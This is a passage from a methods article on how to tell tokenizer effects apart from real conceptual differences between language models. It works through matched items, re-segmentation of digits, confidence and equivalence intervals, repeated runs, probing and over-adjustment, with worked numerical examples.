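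Whether a name is a single token depends on the exact string, including its capitals and any space in front. The list of 7,460 names counted a name if any of eight versions of it, with different capitals and with or without a space in front, was one token. In the usual form, with a capital and a space in front, only about 5,050 names are single tokens in the tokenizers of Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Phi-4. The list must therefore include names that some models would split in an ordinary sentence. This doesn't affect a comparison of embeddings, but anyone who used the list in a questionnaire would have to check it again.

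Matched items are also not a random sample. Nayeem and Rafiei examined almost half a million first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, with 12 tokenizers. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer and only 4,052 in all of them. Frequent and short names were far more likely to be single tokens. The odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for names borne mostly by men as for names borne mostly by women, after adjustment for frequency, length and ethnic group. Among the more common names, 14.9% of those associated with White men were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with 1.4% of those associated with Black women.

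A test restricted to matched names would therefore consist largely of common, male and White names. If two models differed mainly in what they associate with rarer names, the test could easily miss the difference. Nayeem and Rafiei advise evaluators to balance the names by how tokenizers treat them, or to report the groups separately. When comparing concepts, evaluators could also weight the matched items so that rare and frequent words count as much as they did in the full test. Weighting can't help if the matched set has no items of a certain kind, such as the long numbers in the example.

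Adding models shrinks the matched set further. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended another of their experiments to eight models, only 47 of their 100 test pairs were usable in every model. They ran the analysis both on each model's own usable pairs and on the 47 common ones. The broad pattern was the same in both, so the choice of items is less likely to have produced it.

That experiment also illustrates the risk of using unmatched items. It paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens that were similar in frequency, length and demographic associations. The prompts described a candidate and asked for one adjective. In the middle layers of three models, favourable adjectives for a fellowship applicant were on average more accessible after the single-token name, by 0.131 on a weighted scale. Almost all of this came from Qwen3-4B, where the gap was 0.366. It was 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B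 and 0.001 for Ministral-3B. A comparison of Qwen with Llama could therefore depend on how many of the names each model splits. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes the gap, because they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in training.

### Regroup the digits and measure the change

The researcher then has to re-segment the long sums, using separators if the models accept only text. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) put slashes between the letters of words to test whether finer tokens help models recognise rhymes, and used a paired test to compare accuracy with and without the slashes.

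In the example, the researcher gives both models the sums with commas. A stays at 95% and B rises to 92%, which shrinks the gap from 55 percentage points to 3. With commas in the wrong places, B gets 38%, so the gain doesn't come from having more tokens. So 52 of the 55 points depended on the segmentation.

How precise is the figure of 52? B's answers to the 1,000 sums divide as follows:

| | Right with commas | Wrong with commas |
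|---|---|---|
| Right with plain digits | 390 | 10 |
| Wrong with plain digits | 530 | 70 |

Suppose also that A loses 15 sums and gains 15 others, so its total doesn't change. For each sum i, let b<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model is right with plain digits and 0 if it is wrong, and let b′<sub>i</sub> and a′<sub>i</sub> be the same with commas. The change in the gap for that sum is

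d<sub>i</sub> = (b′<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) − (a′<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)

The average of d<sub>i</sub> is 0.52. The variance of B's part is 0.54 − 0.52² ≈ 0.27, since 54% of its answers changed in one direction or the other, and the variance of A's part is 0.03. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the variances add up to 0.30. The 95% interval is then

0.52 ± 1.96 · √(0.30 / 1000) ≈ 0.52 ± 0.034

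or about 49 to 55 percentage points.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without assuming that the changes are unrelated. The researcher draws 1,000 sums at random from the test, allowing repeats and keeping all four answers to each sum together, then recalculates the change in the gap. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, used 2,000 repetitions, with sentences in place of sums, to compare tokenizers at finding names of people, places and organisations in Amharic news.

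### When do three points count as nothing?

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large if the test was too small to detect it. To claim that a gap is negligible, the researcher has to set a margin and show that the gap lies within it. Antall and Saha call a difference an effect if a test rejects zero, equivalent if its 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, and inconclusive if neither holds. They fixed their margins in the analysis code before training any models.

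For the sums with commas, suppose that both models are right on 880, only A on 70, only B on 40, and neither on 10. The 90% interval for the remaining gap is

0.03 ± 1.645 · √( (0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03²) / 1000 ) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.017

or 1.3 to 4.7 points. With a margin of 5 points, this counts as nothing. With a margin of 2 points it doesn't. If the test had only 200 sums and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.8 to 6.8 points, and the result would be inconclusive at either margin.

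With 1,000 sums, the gap is also significantly different from zero, so it meets Antall and Saha's criteria for both an effect and equivalence. Both can hold because A may be slightly better than B, but by too little to matter. A report should give the interval as well as the conclusion.

No published rule sets the margin for a comparison of concepts. One reasonable choice is how much a model's score changes when the researcher merely rewords the question. If rewording changed scores by up to 5 points in a pilot study with other sums, a gap of 3 points would be no larger than an effect of wording. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the gap can justify any conclusion.

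This step tests the tokenizer's effect only when the model is used, so even a clear result doesn't show how the tokenizer affected training. If B had stayed at 40%, that would have been only weak evidence that it lacked the concept.

### Ask about the quantity without the digits

The next step is to ask questions that test the concept in another form, such as whether four million plus three million is closer to seven million or to seventy million. Number words can also cause difficulties, as they did for the twin models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained. But number words don't depend on how digits are grouped into tokens, so a gap that appears with both digits and words is harder to attribute to that grouping.

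In the example, A gets 96% of these questions right and B gets 95%. This agrees with the result for commas, but on its own it would be weaker evidence, because a model can choose seven million without being able to carry a digit. A task different enough from the original to avoid the tokenizer's effect may also no longer test the same concept. Several different tasks are better than one, so the researcher should use several and choose them before knowing which model does well.

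### Repeat the runs

The interval above shows how the result might vary with other sums, but not with other training runs. This limitation doesn't matter if the claim is only about models A and B, though the researcher should still repeat any test in which the model's answers vary by chance. If the claim is more general, such as one about how B's developer trains models, a single trained network provides only one sample.

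Suppose B's developer had trained the same design five times, and the versions scored 89%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 95% with commas. Their standard deviation is about 2.2 points. The difference between two versions would typically be about √2 times as large, or 3.2 points, so a 3-point gap is no more than one would expect between two runs of the same design. The 55-point gap with plain digits is far larger.

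A single training run can change the result of a comparison. Antall and Saha trained five versions of a model whose tokenizer gives related Amharic words a common token. One had an F1 score of 29.4 out of 100, and the other four scored between 21.3 and 23.7. Without the high-scoring run, the model's advantage over one of their control tokenizers fell from 2.9 to 1.7 points. In another experiment, one run failed completely. If they had kept it, a bootstrap over sentences would have shown a significant effect of 13.5 points that did not exist. They excluded it under a rule that rejects any run that scores zero on a separate set of sentences.

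Repeated training runs are rarely available for commercial models, so researchers often can't complete this step. In that case, the conclusion should cover only the particular models compared.

### Where to look inside the models

If the researcher has access to activations, the last step is to look for the concept in both networks. In the example, the researcher could use a linear probe to predict a number's last digit and approximate size from the activations after the model has received the whole number. Suppose the probe gets the last digit right 99% of the time in A and 98% in B, and predicts size equally well in both models. Both the answers and the activations would then be evidence that B represents these properties of long numbers.

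Tokenization can distort this test because, when a word has several tokens, the result can depend on whether one uses the activation at the first token or the average over all of them. Antall and Saha tried both. With the first token, all three versions of their Amharic tokenizer scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below BPE, though these differences weren't significant. With the average, the same tokenizers scored 7.1 to 9.1 points above BPE. These models had about a million parameters and were trained from scratch. In two larger pretrained models, the choice changed the score by less than one point. Comparisons of released models may therefore be less sensitive to this choice, but trying more than one readout takes little extra work.

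A failed probe is hard to interpret because, as Baeumel and colleagues note, probes measure whether information can be decoded, not whether it is present. The information might be in a form that a linear probe can't use, or at another layer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. In Nayeem and Rafiei's experiment, a single-token name made a job candidate seem more competent in the middle layers (by 0.072) but less competent at the output (by 0.100). Two models could therefore look alike in their middle layers and still answer differently, or the reverse.

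### Why not simply adjust for tokenization?

Statistically controlling for the number of tokens in each item misses differences in where the tokenizers split the text. It can also remove a real difference between concepts, because token count is associated with the tokenizer's effects during training as well as when the model is used.

Suppose there are eight models. Four split numbers into single digits and have learned the ten-step cycle that gives a number's last digit. The other four have tokens of six digits and haven't learned it, like the small network in the experiment on six-digit addition. On questions about the last digits of six-digit numbers, the first four models score 90% and the others 60%. A six-digit number takes six tokens in the first group and one in the second, so a regression fits the scores perfectly:

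score = 60 + 6 · (tokens − 1)

After adjustment the gap is zero, even though only half of the networks have the ten-step cycle. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. A gap of zero is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the models differ for reasons unrelated to their tokenizers, but it wrongly suggests that their concepts are the same.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used milder controls. It compared more than 40 language models with human judgments about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as whether a robin is a typical bird. Encoders, which are built to represent a whole text, tended to match the human categories better than much larger models of the usual kind, which are built to continue a text. BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, was among the best.

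To check whether tokenizers could explain differences between the models, Shani and colleagues grouped the models by tokenizer, counted tokens per item and measured how much the vocabularies overlapped. They report that neither token counts nor tokenization patterns correlated with their results. BERT's and Gemma's tokenizers both averaged 1.65 tokens per item, so the number of tokens can't explain why, on one set of 552 items, BERT-large's embeddings correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.275 and Gemma 7B's at only 0.100.

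The overlap between vocabularies, which often exceeded 60%, is less reassuring. Shani and colleagues take it as evidence that tokenization alone can't explain the differences between models. But BERT's vocabulary shared less than 16% with any other group, so the argument doesn't cover BERT, which was one of the models that did best. You also can't tell much from overlap about how words are split, because that depends on the merge rules too, as with GPT-2's split of "Thing". And before measuring overlap, they removed the marks that distinguish a token at the start of a word from the same letters inside one, although a model has separate embeddings for the two.

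Models in the same tokenizer group receive the same tokens. Within the Qwen group, the correlation with typicality on the same 552 items ranged from 0.027 to 0.134, and differences in tokenization can't have caused this variation. Shani and colleagues also compared a few families with matched training data, and encoders still did better. That comparison controls for training data but not for the tokenizer.

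Separating the parts of a tokenizer's effect on training takes additional trained models. Antall and Saha prove that the scores of two models with different tokenizers are compatible with any division of the gap between them. Their own tokenizer differed from BPE in two ways. It cut words more finely, and it gave words with the same root, such as the Amharic for "he broke" and "it was broken", a common token. They therefore trained a third model whose tokenizer cut words just as finely but assigned the root tokens at random. If S is the score, T their tokenizer, B the BPE baseline and R the randomised version, then

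S(T) − S(B) = [S(R) − S(B)] + [S(T) − S(R)]

The first bracket is the effect of finer cuts and the second that of meaningful roots. They did this twice, with different code and different methods of finding roots:

| | Finer cuts | Meaningful roots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | +4.25 | +4.86 | +9.11 |
| Second study | −3.39 | +4.65 | +1.25 |

In the second study, the two effects nearly cancelled, so comparing only the two original tokenizers would have been inconclusive, even though the roots helped about as much as before. A small gap between two models can likewise result from opposing effects, so the items are worth re-segmenting even when the models seem to agree. This method can't be applied to released models because it requires training each version from scratch.

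### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the researcher has removed under-trained tokens and set the margin in advance. Its conclusions follow from the reasoning above, but no published study has tested how often they are right.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gap falls within the margin after re-segmentation, and there is none on tasks without digits or spelling | The gap was mostly an access failure and is no evidence of different concepts |
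| The gap remains on matched items, re-segmented items and other tasks, exceeds the variation between runs, and probes find the concept in only one model | The concepts probably differ; the tokenizer may have caused this in training |
| The gap remains everywhere, but probes find the concept in both models | The models probably use the concept differently; whether the concepts themselves differ, cannot tell |
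| The gap remains after re-segmentation but is absent on matched items and other tasks | Cannot tell; the new segmentation may be unfamiliar, or one model may lack a procedure for the harder items |
| The answers agree under every segmentation, but the activations differ | The models behave alike; they may represent the concept differently |
| The models share a tokenizer and fail on the same items | Cannot tell until both have been tested with other segmentations |
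| The interval is wider than the margin and includes zero | Cannot tell; the test needs more items |
| There are no suitable matched items, and re-segmentation is impossible | Cannot tell |

Models A and B fit the first row. B's 40% score on plain digits reflects how it handles long numbers in their usual form. That matters to anyone who wants to use B for arithmetic, but it isn't a reason to think B's concept of addition differs from A's. The probes add some support for a shared concept, but they covered only last digits and size, so the two models could still add by different procedures.
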